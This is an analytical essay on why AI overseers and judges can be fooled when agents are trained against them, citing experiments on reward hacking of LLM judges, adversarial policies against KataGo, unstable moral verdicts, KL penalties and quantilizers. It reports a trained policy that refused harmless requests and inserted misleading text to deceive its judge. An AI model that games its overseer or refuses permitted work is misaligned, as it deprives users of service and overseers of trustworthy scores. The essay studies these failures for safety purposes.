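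The accepted wrong answers were ordinary, fluent solutions, so developers who looked only for strange outputs, such as the punctuation and empty promises in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, would miss them. In one answer, the policy correctly works out how many pictures each of three children drew, then adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127 cases and an arithmetic slip in 54.

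A judge's accuracy also leaves much of its exploitability unexplained. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC, but their fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67, respectively. Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a judge made it more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit. Wang therefore limits the conclusion about AUC to general-purpose models that have not been specially trained as judges. Wang also looked for a better predictor, but the best candidate did no better than AUC on three new judges.

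Wang is the paper's only author. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and drafted the text under Wang's direction. Wang recorded a plan for each stage before it began, but chose some measures, including the late fooled fraction, after seeing part of the results.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Thinking longer about each case might also make a more capable overseer harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on responses to general user requests, which have no answer key. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored a large set of responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning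 first, most of them after learning to imitate the gold standard's reasoning.

The researchers then trained policies against the judges and used the gold standard to score the results. In this table, an agreement of 100 means a judge always matched the gold standard on existing responses, and 0 means it agreed no more often than chance.

| Judge (parameters) | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold standard's score during policy training |
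|---|---|---|
| Immediate score (14 billion) | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Immediate score with a marking guide (14 billion) | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning learned without the gold standard's example (8 billion) | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning copied from the gold standard (4 billion) | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning copied from the gold standard (8 billion) | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

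Judges' agreement on existing responses poorly predicted what happened in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to severe reward hacking, while one with the lowest agreement produced policies that the gold standard rated very highly. Among the judges that gave immediate scores, larger ones led to gold-standard ratings that peaked higher and fell later, but every policy eventually exploited its judge.

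One policy, built from the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, declined harmless requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusals as correct. It did this consistently in the 100 or so outputs that the researchers examined. Without those outputs, the scores would have suggested that copied reasoning had solved the problem. The gold standard's scores for policies trained this way rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply, which suggests that the policies had found a strategy that worked.

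The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This small model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which are far more capable. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's other portion, which consists of harder general requests. A second policy, trained by a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder requests. It also relied on misleading text, some of which led GPT-4.1 to treat requirements the policy had invented as the user's own.

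An 8-billion-parameter policy fooled gpt-oss-120b, so a lead in general capability is not enough to protect an overseer. The large model still failed to detect this particular pattern after Liu and colleagues added rules against it to the model's instructions. A plausible explanation is that the small judge had learned the large model's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the policy was in effect training against a copy of the large model. When small judges learned to reason without imitating the large model, policies fooled the judge they trained against but not the large model. This suggests a risk in training small judges to imitate a larger overseer, because an exploit that works on the imitator may also work on the original.

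The result has limits. Policies built from two other models did worse on the benchmark, and no human ratings show how good any of the policies really were. The judge, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and a newer one might detect what it missed.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, the program in the overseer's role can be far better than any human. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to attack it. It uses a neural network to estimate who is winning and then searches ahead through possible moves. Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives it a rating of 4,629 when it examines about 1,000 positions per move, compared with 3,832 for the top-ranked human. A difference that large corresponds to winning about 99% of games.

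Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see its parameters. When KataGo played without search, an early version of the attacker tricked it into ending the game while behind on points. Training this version took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to prevent the trick, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the repaired program, which produced an attacker that used a different method.

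This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures all of it. It won every game against KataGo without search and 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72%, although that figure comes from only 50 games. More search helped KataGo, but even with about 2,400 times as much, it won less than a third of its games.

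The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily, so no single scale of ability can predict who will win among the three. A human expert could learn the attacker's method from its games, so the method does not depend on superhuman calculation. One of the researchers used it without computer help and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. People had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited this flaw before.

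KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the group. An overseer with the same weakness would approve a bad plan with great confidence.

A supporter of the gap account could reply that the relevant skill is beating KataGo, not playing Go in general, and that the attacker was better at that. A model of oversight by Engels and colleagues, which Wang cites as a motive for the gap account, does measure skill separately for each task. This reply defends the account but removes most of its practical value, because developers could know that their overseer was more skilled in the relevant sense only after seeing how well agents trained against it could fool it.

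### Attempts to defend Go programs

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have trained it on positions taken from the ring attack. After some months, KataGo almost always beat the original attacker. But after the researchers trained the attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo met a series of new attacks instead of a fixed collection. In the other, they replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. New attackers beat every defended program:

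| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an online account of the same research. The account also reports that this attacker won 65% of games when KataGo examined only 4,096 positions per move. The May 2024 version had also trained on that attacker's positions, but the researchers trained another attacker that beat it in most games. The transformer program was weaker than KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes it as just short of superhuman.

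These defences increased the computing needed for an attack, and each defended program learned to resist the attackers it had trained against. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

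Most of the successful attacks were similar. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attack on the transformer and one of those on the nine-round program still involved capturing a ring-shaped group. The attacks differed in details such as the ring's size and what lay inside it. These differences don't matter to human players, and an amateur who has learned to watch for the ring can handle every version. The programs had learned to deal with particular rings, but apparently not with rings in general.

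Similarly, after seeing examples of agents removing patients who missed a reply deadline, a hospital overseer might learn to reject deadlines but still approve a plan that removes patients who fail to confirm their address.

Go programs may have fewer weaknesses than these failed defences suggest, because fixing one general misunderstanding could stop many attacks at once. But the researchers also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

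### What might carry over to a superintelligent overseer

Gleave concluded from the Go results that AI overseers are probably all exploitable, but allowed that a superintelligence might be an exception. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance as AI becomes more capable.

A general overseer may do better than KataGo. KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is why it never learned to judge ring-shaped groups correctly. It also can't read an explanation of its mistake, whereas an overseer built from a language model could. Explanations aren't a reliable remedy yet, since gpt-oss-120b was still fooled by a deception that its instructions warned against. A much more capable model might apply such a warning better.

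In other respects Go should have been an easy case. Each turn allows only a few hundred possible moves, and the rules determine who has won. KataGo had also trained entirely against an opponent trying to beat it. An overseer that reads hospital plans faces far more possible inputs, and often no one can tell whether it was right until much later, if ever.

The main attacks on KataGo and its defended versions used between about 5% and 26% of the computing that had gone into training the program they beat. An outsider might not have that much computing to attack a future overseer, but developers may use a comparable amount to train the agents it supervises. If the overseer's approval is the reward, all of that training pushes the agents towards exploiting its errors.

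The best evidence that a more capable overseer is harder to fool is that policies fooled larger judges less within each of the three families Wang compared. In the Qwen2.5 family, the fooled fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.37 as the judge grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. If the decline continued, a very large judge might be nearly impossible to fool by the same methods. But the largest judge had only 8 billion parameters and was paired only with the smaller policy, so the experiments can't show whether the decline continues or what happens when agents grow as well. Deeper search in KataGo shows that extra capability can bring diminishing returns.

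Greater capability also corrects errors of fact more readily than errors in what an overseer values. KataGo was wrong about who was winning, and Wang's judges were wrong about whether an answer was correct. A better reasoner should make such mistakes less often. But an overseer may also know what a plan would do and still score it too highly, because its learned value model U gives the wrong weight to the result. If its training rewarded it for predicting what the hospital's managers would approve, a more capable overseer would reproduce their mistakes more faithfully. It might understand that the managers would later regret a decision, but that knowledge would protect patients only if the overseer's score took it into account.

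## How robust the overseer's judgments would need to be

Developers can hold an overseer to one of three standards. Typical accuracy is how often it judges ordinary inputs correctly, such as the proposals that hospital managers wrote before agents took over. Accuracy under selection is how often it correctly judges what its agents produce after training or a search has favoured high scores. Worst-case accuracy means judging every possible input correctly, including inputs that no agent would ever write.

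The hospital overseer whose blind spot covers one plan in 10,000 judges typical plans very accurately, but it will probably pick a plan in that blind spot when it chooses among 10,000 plans.

Worst-case accuracy would remove this problem, because U would be close to V on every plan. Nobody can confirm such accuracy by testing, because a 1,000-word text from a 10,000-word vocabulary can take 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. Safety also doesn't require accuracy on all of these texts, since almost all are gibberish and an overseer could misjudge them harmlessly if agents never submitted them.

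Safety depends on how accurately the overseer judges outputs that have been selected for its approval. This accuracy is hard to measure in advance because it changes as the agents change. Wang's judges, for example, accepted more wrong answers as the policies trained, although the judges stayed the same.

### What a million proposals would require

Suppose an overseer will judge a million proposals, and people will tolerate a 1% chance that it falsely approves even one. If each proposal independently has a probability p of falling into a blind spot, the requirement is:

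(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≥ 0.99

To keep the chance of any false approval across a million independent judgments to about 1%, the overseer's chance of a false approval on each judgment must be at most about one in 100 million. An overseer with an error rate of one in a million would be right 99.9999% of the time but would still have a 63% chance of at least one false approval.

Developers could try to confirm the lower rate by having trusted experts check the overseer's verdicts on randomly drawn proposals. If p were one in 100 million, the chance of no false approvals in n proposals would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than p, this chance must be no more than 5%, so n must be about 3/p, or 300 million proposals without a false approval. If the experts found one false approval, the developers would need about 474 million proposals in total.

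Checking 300 million proposals at ten minutes each would take 25,000 experts about a year of full-time work. The experts would also have to be almost perfect, since a false approval goes uncounted if the expert wrongly passes the plan too. A smaller test of 10,000 proposals without a failure would only show that the false approval rate is probably below one in 3,300, which could still mean about 300 false approvals in a million.

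The calculation assumes that proposals are independent. If many agents copy from one library of approved plans, false approvals will tend to come in clusters. At the same average rate, clustering makes it more likely that no false approvals occur, but also more likely that if any do, there are thousands.

The test also has to use the same mixture of proposals that the overseer will later judge, and that mixture changes once agents train on the overseer's verdicts.

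### How far a policy must move to reach a rare blind spot

KL divergence gives a way to measure how much protection a blind spot's rarity provides. Suppose a policy starts with probability p of writing a blind-spot proposal and ends up writing nothing else. The smallest change that achieves this keeps the relative frequencies of the blind-spot proposals and drops everything else. Each remaining proposal becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the logarithm in the KL formula equals ln(1/p) for all of them, and the policy has moved:

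KL = −ln p

For a blind spot of one in 100 million, this is about 18.4 nats. Over a 2,000-token proposal, that averages less than 0.01 nats per token, so each choice of word could look almost unchanged.

Much smaller movements can already do great harm. If a share q of the policy's proposals ends up in the blind spot, the smallest possible divergence is:

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

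| Share of proposals in the blind spot | Smallest KL divergence (nats) | Expected false approvals per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (before training) | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 500,000 |
| 100% | 18.4 | 1,000,000 |

An overseer that passed a test on 300 million proposals could still make 10,000 false approvals in the next million if the distribution of its agents' proposals shifted from the test distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats.

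Real training runs cover comparable distances. In Wang's experiments, which had no KL penalty, the smaller policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats by the time its fooled fraction against a 3-billion-parameter judge reached 0.3. The larger policy had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats at the same point against a 7-billion-parameter judge. Only two of those four runs recorded the distance this way.

These figures don't show that the same policies would have found a blind spot of one in 100 million. The two judges accepted 27% and 22% of wrong answers from the start, so the policies were often rewarded for exploiting them. A policy that almost never writes a blind-spot proposal would very rarely be rewarded for exploiting that flaw.

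Training also moved the model much further than the rise in accepted wrong answers required. If the judges' errors had been spread evenly over the problems, little more than 0.1 nats could have produced that rise. The other changes may have been improvements, changes of style or random drift. So a complete takeover is possible only at 18.4 nats or more, and an ordinary training run could move the model that far without finding the blind spot. An agent that reasons about its overseer could find it more directly.

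### How the harm of a mistake changes the requirement

A 1% chance of any false approval in a million proposals is a suitable limit if one mistake could be catastrophic. It would be absurdly strict for a rota that leaves a ward slightly overstaffed for a week. Here are the same calculations for three levels of tolerance:

| Tolerated in a million proposals | Largest blind spot | Test proposals without a failure | Distance to a full takeover (nats) |
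|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false approvals on average | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9.2 |
| 1 false approval on average | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 13.8 |
| 1% chance of any false approval | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 18.4 |

The strictest requirement needs a test 10,000 times as large as the most lenient one does, but it only doubles the distance a policy must move. Making errors rarer is therefore an inefficient way to protect an overseer from strong selection.

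People can tolerate more false approvals if they can quickly notice them and undo their effects. Reversing the plan itself may not be enough. A hospital can put removed patients back on its waiting list in an afternoon, but by then someone with cancer may have gone untreated for months.

The overseer also does harm when it refuses good proposals. Let B be the benefit of approving a good proposal and H the harm of approving a bad one. If r is the probability that a proposal is bad, approval is worthwhile on average when:

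r / (1 − r) < B / H

If approving a bad proposal does 1,000 times as much harm as approving a good one does good, the overseer should refuse any proposal with more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of being bad. Among proposals with a one-in-500 chance of being bad, it would refuse 499 good ones for every bad one. That much caution may be right for a plan to close an emergency department, but applying it to every routine request could leave the hospital unable to treat anyone on time.

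### How reliable current judges are

An overseer can trade false approvals for false refusals by raising its pass mark, but only if bad proposals tend to score lower than good ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that some AI judges barely meet this condition when deciding whether a language model's answer to a harmful request is harmful. Researchers often rely on such judges to count how many attacks on a model succeed.

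The study tried five kinds of attack on four models and compared the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's when harmful requests were sent without any trick. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's answers, depending on the attack (0.5 is chance), so changing its threshold couldn't have made it reliable.

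The human labellers saw only answers that a different judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the near-chance accuracy applies only to a difficult subset of what a judge would see. The study also focuses on harmless answers that judges called harmful, which is the opposite error from a safety overseer approving something harmful.

Someone attacking the model, however, succeeds when the judge labels an answer harmful. One attack generated up to 10,000 answers per request and kept the one a judge considered most likely to be harmful. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors, because it had largely been selecting answers that the judge wrongly considered harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites earlier research on the opposite error, in which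 optimized text could make judges classify every harmful output as safe.

Judges can also become much less accurate on cases their developers didn't use to adjust them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated software on a five-point scale. After its developers adjusted its instructions using 15 collections of code, its scores exactly matched those of human experts 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 collections, they matched 51.9% of the time.

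The full set includes the original 15. If the judge still matched the experts on 12 of those, it matched the reference score on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But the reference scores for those 39 came from another model, which the developers had adjusted until it was within 0.3 points of the human scores on average, so some of the apparent drop may be that model's error. Exact agreement is also a strict test, and the judge was off by an average of 0.57 points. This field report has a single author, Wahi, and small test sets.

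In its worst errors, the judge misjudged flaws it had noticed. In one case it gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. A hospital overseer could similarly notice that a plan removes patients who don't reply from the waiting list, and praise the plan for keeping the list up to date.

Wahi also shows how selection can exploit a judge of written explanations. An AI system that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its scores began to fill every explanation with terms that the judge scored highly. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems in contracts.

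### How rewording changes moral judgments

Most experiments on exploiting AI judges use mathematics, code or other tasks in which someone can check the answer. An overseer that judges by human values would often have to decide questions with no known correct answer. Researchers can still test whether its judgments are stable by rewording a case without changing the facts, which shouldn't normally change the verdict.

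In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had a language model rewrite each story in 11 ways and asked four other models who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that all kept the central conflict.

Small changes to a story, such as a different time of day, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Repetition alone would produce about the same rate, since the models gave different verdicts on 4% to 13% of unchanged stories when rerun. Retelling a story from a different point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. The retellings also removed the forum's jargon, so the point of view may not explain the whole effect.

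The placement of instructions mattered nearly as much. Moving them from the user's message to the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts on the original stories, and asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%.

In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the story ended with him saying "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking a question, three of the four blamed him. An agent that insisted on its good intentions might therefore fail to win approval, but one that could test many wordings would learn which ones worked.

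Not every changed verdict is a false approval. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. Much of the instability may therefore come from closely balanced cases. However, 58% of the changes caused by rewriting the story reversed the judgment of whether the narrator was to blame at all. The four models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

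Newer models also changed their answers when the question was reworded. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on 14 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, Elkins and Chun asked the models whether they agreed that someone should take an action and, separately, whether they agreed that the person should not. The models agreed with one another 73% of the time on the first wording and 59% on the second.

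Four small models (1 billion to 4 billion parameters) were far less stable. They agreed 24% of the time with the statement that people should take the action and disagreed 77% of the time with the statement that people should not, so they mostly disagreed with whichever statement they saw.

A model could consistently reject both statements if it thought an action was allowed but not required, but human coders found that explanation in only one of 198 responses. They also found that simple agree-or-disagree answers overstated real endorsement by 38%, so the true swings are smaller than the raw figures.

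Whether reasoning helps is unclear. Elkins and Chun found that a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57% less sensitive to framing than the version that doesn't. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five families of models with reasoning switched on and off. It found that reasoning changed which ethical theories the models said they were applying, but the direction of the change differed between families.

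A stable judgment can still be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model itself had scored, and its judgments became steady when the order of the material changed. But when each side of a conflict narrated it in turn, the model still sided with both narrators about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%). It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). An overseer could likewise approve the five-day deadline however an agent worded it.

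These studies measure how often arbitrary changes alter a verdict. An agent selected for high scores keeps the wording that scores highest, so it could score better than the average rewording would. But none of the studies involved training agents to exploit moral judgments, so they can't show how quickly agents would learn to.

### When the overseer can abstain

An overseer could abstain when a proposal is unlike anything it learned from, and leave the decision to people. Suppose its blind spot covers one proposal in a million, and it abstains on 99% of those proposals. Then only one proposal in 100 million would lead to a false approval, which meets the strictest requirement in the table, at least before agents train against the overseer.

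Referring unfamiliar cases to people works if the overseer can recognise most of the cases it would get wrong as unfamiliar, and if those cases are then handled safely. People may be able to judge them with more time or better information. If they can't, the hospital can keep its present arrangements, provided that doing nothing isn't dangerous. The number of referrals also has to be manageable. Referring 1% of a million proposals gives people 10,000 to examine, and if agents develop an entirely new way of running hospitals, almost all their proposals may be unfamiliar.

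Selecting for approved proposals weakens the protection that abstaining provides. If the overseer abstains on 99% of the proposals in its blind spot, a policy has to move only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, further from its starting point before every proposal it writes is wrongly approved. If only approved proposals earn a reward, training favours those that avoid a referral. Some will avoid it because they are clearer and better supported, and others because they make a strange plan look ordinary. The deadline plan already looks ordinary, since it consists of routine letters and file closures.

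The overseer's estimate of its own uncertainty therefore also has to stay reliable when plans are selected for high scores. An agent needs a bad plan that gets both a high score and a low uncertainty estimate. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, such a plan is harder to find than one that only needs a high score, but the same misunderstanding can cause both. KataGo, for instance, was very confident while falling for the ring attack.

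Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives one practical measure of its uncertainty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models about the same unchanged story up to 15 times and found that stories with more varied verdicts were more likely to get a different verdict after rewriting. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model. The estimated chance that a rewrite would change the verdict was 15% to 25% for stories whose verdicts hardly varied, and 35% to 55% for those whose verdicts varied a great deal. Referring the less consistent cases to people would therefore catch many unstable judgments but still miss a good many.

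Confident language is a worse guide. Changing the point of view made verdicts less stable, but the models' explanations became slightly more assertive.

Several judges can also agree and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. For at least three of the four judges, accuracy was no more than 30% on cases that the other three all got wrong. The study also cites research showing that AI judges of harmful content are overconfident, especially when they face attacks or answers from unfamiliar models. Even on the 41 requests that judges handled best, chosen using human labels, average accuracy was only 70%.

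The format of the question can discourage abstention. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a story without asking for a verdict, 21.0% of the replies assigned no blame, compared with 2.0% or less when the models were given set verdicts to choose from. Elkins and Chun found that an AI system classifying other models' answers tended to label abstentions as agreement or disagreement. A hospital that passes its overseer's remarks through another language model could lose a warning in the same way.

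### Whether worst-case accuracy is necessary

An overseer's worst errors might not matter if nothing ever looks for them. The forum question *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* led to a long argument about this. The person who asked understood why a public chatbot must withstand hostile users, but not why a powerful system's safety properties would be attacked. On this view, if the system itself is trying to break them, its designers have already made a serious mistake, and making the properties stronger may not help.

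Some of those who replied thought optimization was enough to cause the problem, even without hostility. One compared it to a role-playing game in which the players discover that bread, garlic and a healing potion make an enormous explosion. The players have nothing against the person running the game, but their discovery ruins every battle that person had planned. Similarly, an agent that searches for whatever its value model rates highest could find errors in that model without meaning any harm.

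Others answered that a sensible agent wouldn't search in this way. People also have flawed judgment, and they manage by not seeking out whatever would fool them most. One participant imagined a genie offering a 30,000-word book, perfectly designed to convince its reader that it solves AI alignment. A reader who knows how the genie wrote the book has good reason not to trust it. By the same reasoning, an agent that cares about diamonds would look for ways to make diamonds, and would have no reason to look for fakes that fit its concept of a diamond.

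The opposing side replied that the agent wouldn't regard such objects as fakes. If they qualified as diamonds under its values and were easier to produce, an intelligent agent could openly choose them as a good way to satisfy those values. This part of the disagreement is about how agents form plans, and neither side had an experiment to settle it.

The argument for needing less robustness is weaker for an overseer than for an agent acting on its own values. Such an agent can decline to search for flaws in those values, but an overseer doesn't control what its agents search for. Training them to win its approval encourages them to find whatever it will approve, including things it approves by mistake. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar distinction between helper systems and the main systems they train. It focuses mainly on weaknesses in the helper,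 because the helper's errors can corrupt the main system's values. A main system with good values might be safe even if someone could fool it, especially if it could repair itself.

Part of the argument is about what "adversarially robust" means. It can mean resisting someone who wants a high U and a low V. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that people often need only the weaker property that strong selection for U also produces correspondingly strong selection for V. The hospital overseer in the worked example lacks even this property, because choosing from too many plans lowers the expected V. The participant added that the weaker property may require the stronger one if U and V compete for a limited resource, since raising U then takes some of that resource away from V, as an adversary would.

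An example about pictures of faces suggests how much robustness is enough. Suppose a program scores how much an image looks like a face, but gives enormous scores to certain meaningless patterns. One participant expected that the highest-scoring of 10,000 pictures from a good face generator would still be a face, because the generator almost never produces those patterns. An opponent agreed, but pointed out that with enough pictures to select from, one of those patterns will appear and score highest.

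The overseer's judgments need to be more robust when the agents are trained on its approval. Suppose the agents imitate experienced managers, and one in 100 million of their plans exploits a blind spot in the overseer's judgment. If the overseer chooses among 10,000 plans, there is only a 0.01% chance that any of them exploits it. When the overseer's approval is also the agents' reward, training can make such plans more common, so the overseer has to be right about everything that training could lead the agents to write.

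## Limiting the search and repairing the overseer

Developers can reduce the harm from the overseer's errors while keeping its approval as the agents' goal. They can limit how strongly training or a search selects for approval, so that agents rarely find actions the overseer wrongly approves, or they can correct the overseer as people discover its mistakes.

### Penalising distance from the starting policy

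A KL penalty lowers a policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point. Training then maximises:

expected U − λ × KL

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output y by e^(U(y)/λ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the hospital's agent initially writes a deadline plan in 1 of every 10,000 proposals, and the overseer scores these plans 5 points higher than all other proposals. The best policy then writes deadline plans 0.12% of the time with λ = 2, 1.5% with λ = 1, and 69% with λ = 0.5. Developers who don't know how far U overrates these plans can't tell which λ is safe. The penalty also holds back an honest improvement just as much if it is equally rare and scores equally well, because KL divergence measures only how much the policy has changed.

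Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not measurably improve it at any given distance from the starting policy, so the effect on the gold score was much like that of ending training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, widening its gap with the gold score. The researchers caution that the result may depend heavily on other training settings.

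Liu and colleagues also found no benefit in a 2026 experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first, using KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every policy showed similar reward hacking when scored by the gold standard. A large enough penalty would have prevented this by keeping the policy close to its starting point, but it would also have prevented most of the improvement. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the overseer's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn a very high reward within a KL limit without any gain in true value.

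### Why early stopping needs trusted labels

If true quality rises and then falls during training, developers could stop at the peak, but the overseer's score won't show them where it is because that score keeps rising. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the judges' top score, 9 out of 9, while the policies' gold-standard scores fell. The formulas fitted by Gao and colleagues can locate a peak, but only after someone has measured enough gold scores to estimate α and β.

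The hospital could ask trusted experts to check a sample of proposals from each new version of the policy. If 1% of the proposals exploit a blind spot, the experts would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one, or about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1%. This check works only for proposals that experts can judge.

A stronger AI judge can't always replace the experts. The policy that learned to deceive Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge kept getting higher scores from it, so developers relying on those scores would have had no reason to stop training.

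Even a perfectly timed stop may gain little, since training against a judge barely improved accuracy in the experiments by Wang.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to limit selection, using an agent called a quantilizer. A quantilizer, as described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the ones people would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

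Suppose the base consists of plans that hospital managers would write. The quantilizer never picks a plan outside the top fraction, and it picks each plan inside it at most 1/q times as often as the managers would write it. If harm can't be negative, this gives:

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the base) / q

If q = 0.01 and the base harm is a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01, or one in 100, however badly U ranks the plans.

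In the earlier example of selection, one proposal in 10,000 had a V of −10 and outscored every ordinary proposal. The chance that a quantilizer picks such a proposal reaches the full limit, because these proposals are always in the top fraction:

| Fraction q | Chance of a blind-spot plan | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.23 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.77 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.16 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −10 |

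Choosing the best of n plans gives a similar guarantee, since it can make any plan at most n times as likely. An ordinary KL limit is much weaker because it restricts the average change over all outputs, not how much more likely each one can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 moves up to 4.6 nats from its base. Another policy could move the same distance and write blind-spot plans 57% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

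Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee holds. True value is U plus whatever U leaves out, and the guarantee requires a limit on how much value the omissions can add. Without that limit, good plans can offset bad ones in the base's average. Suppose half of the managers' plans have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and half have an unmeasured harm of 100. These average to zero, but if the harmful plans score slightly higher on U, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those. When omissions can add or remove unlimited value, only plain imitation of the base has a guarantee.

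Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the measured reward was how far it leaned forward, so an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned over and fell. The other tasks were driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball without trapping the ball to collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers did better on the true goal than the reward maximiser in all three tasks. However, a quantilizer was clearly better than imitating all the human demonstrations only at hopping, with q = 0.01, and quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. In theory, quantilizers should have helped most at pinball, but in practice they only approximated the demonstrations in the top fraction.

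### Choosing a base distribution

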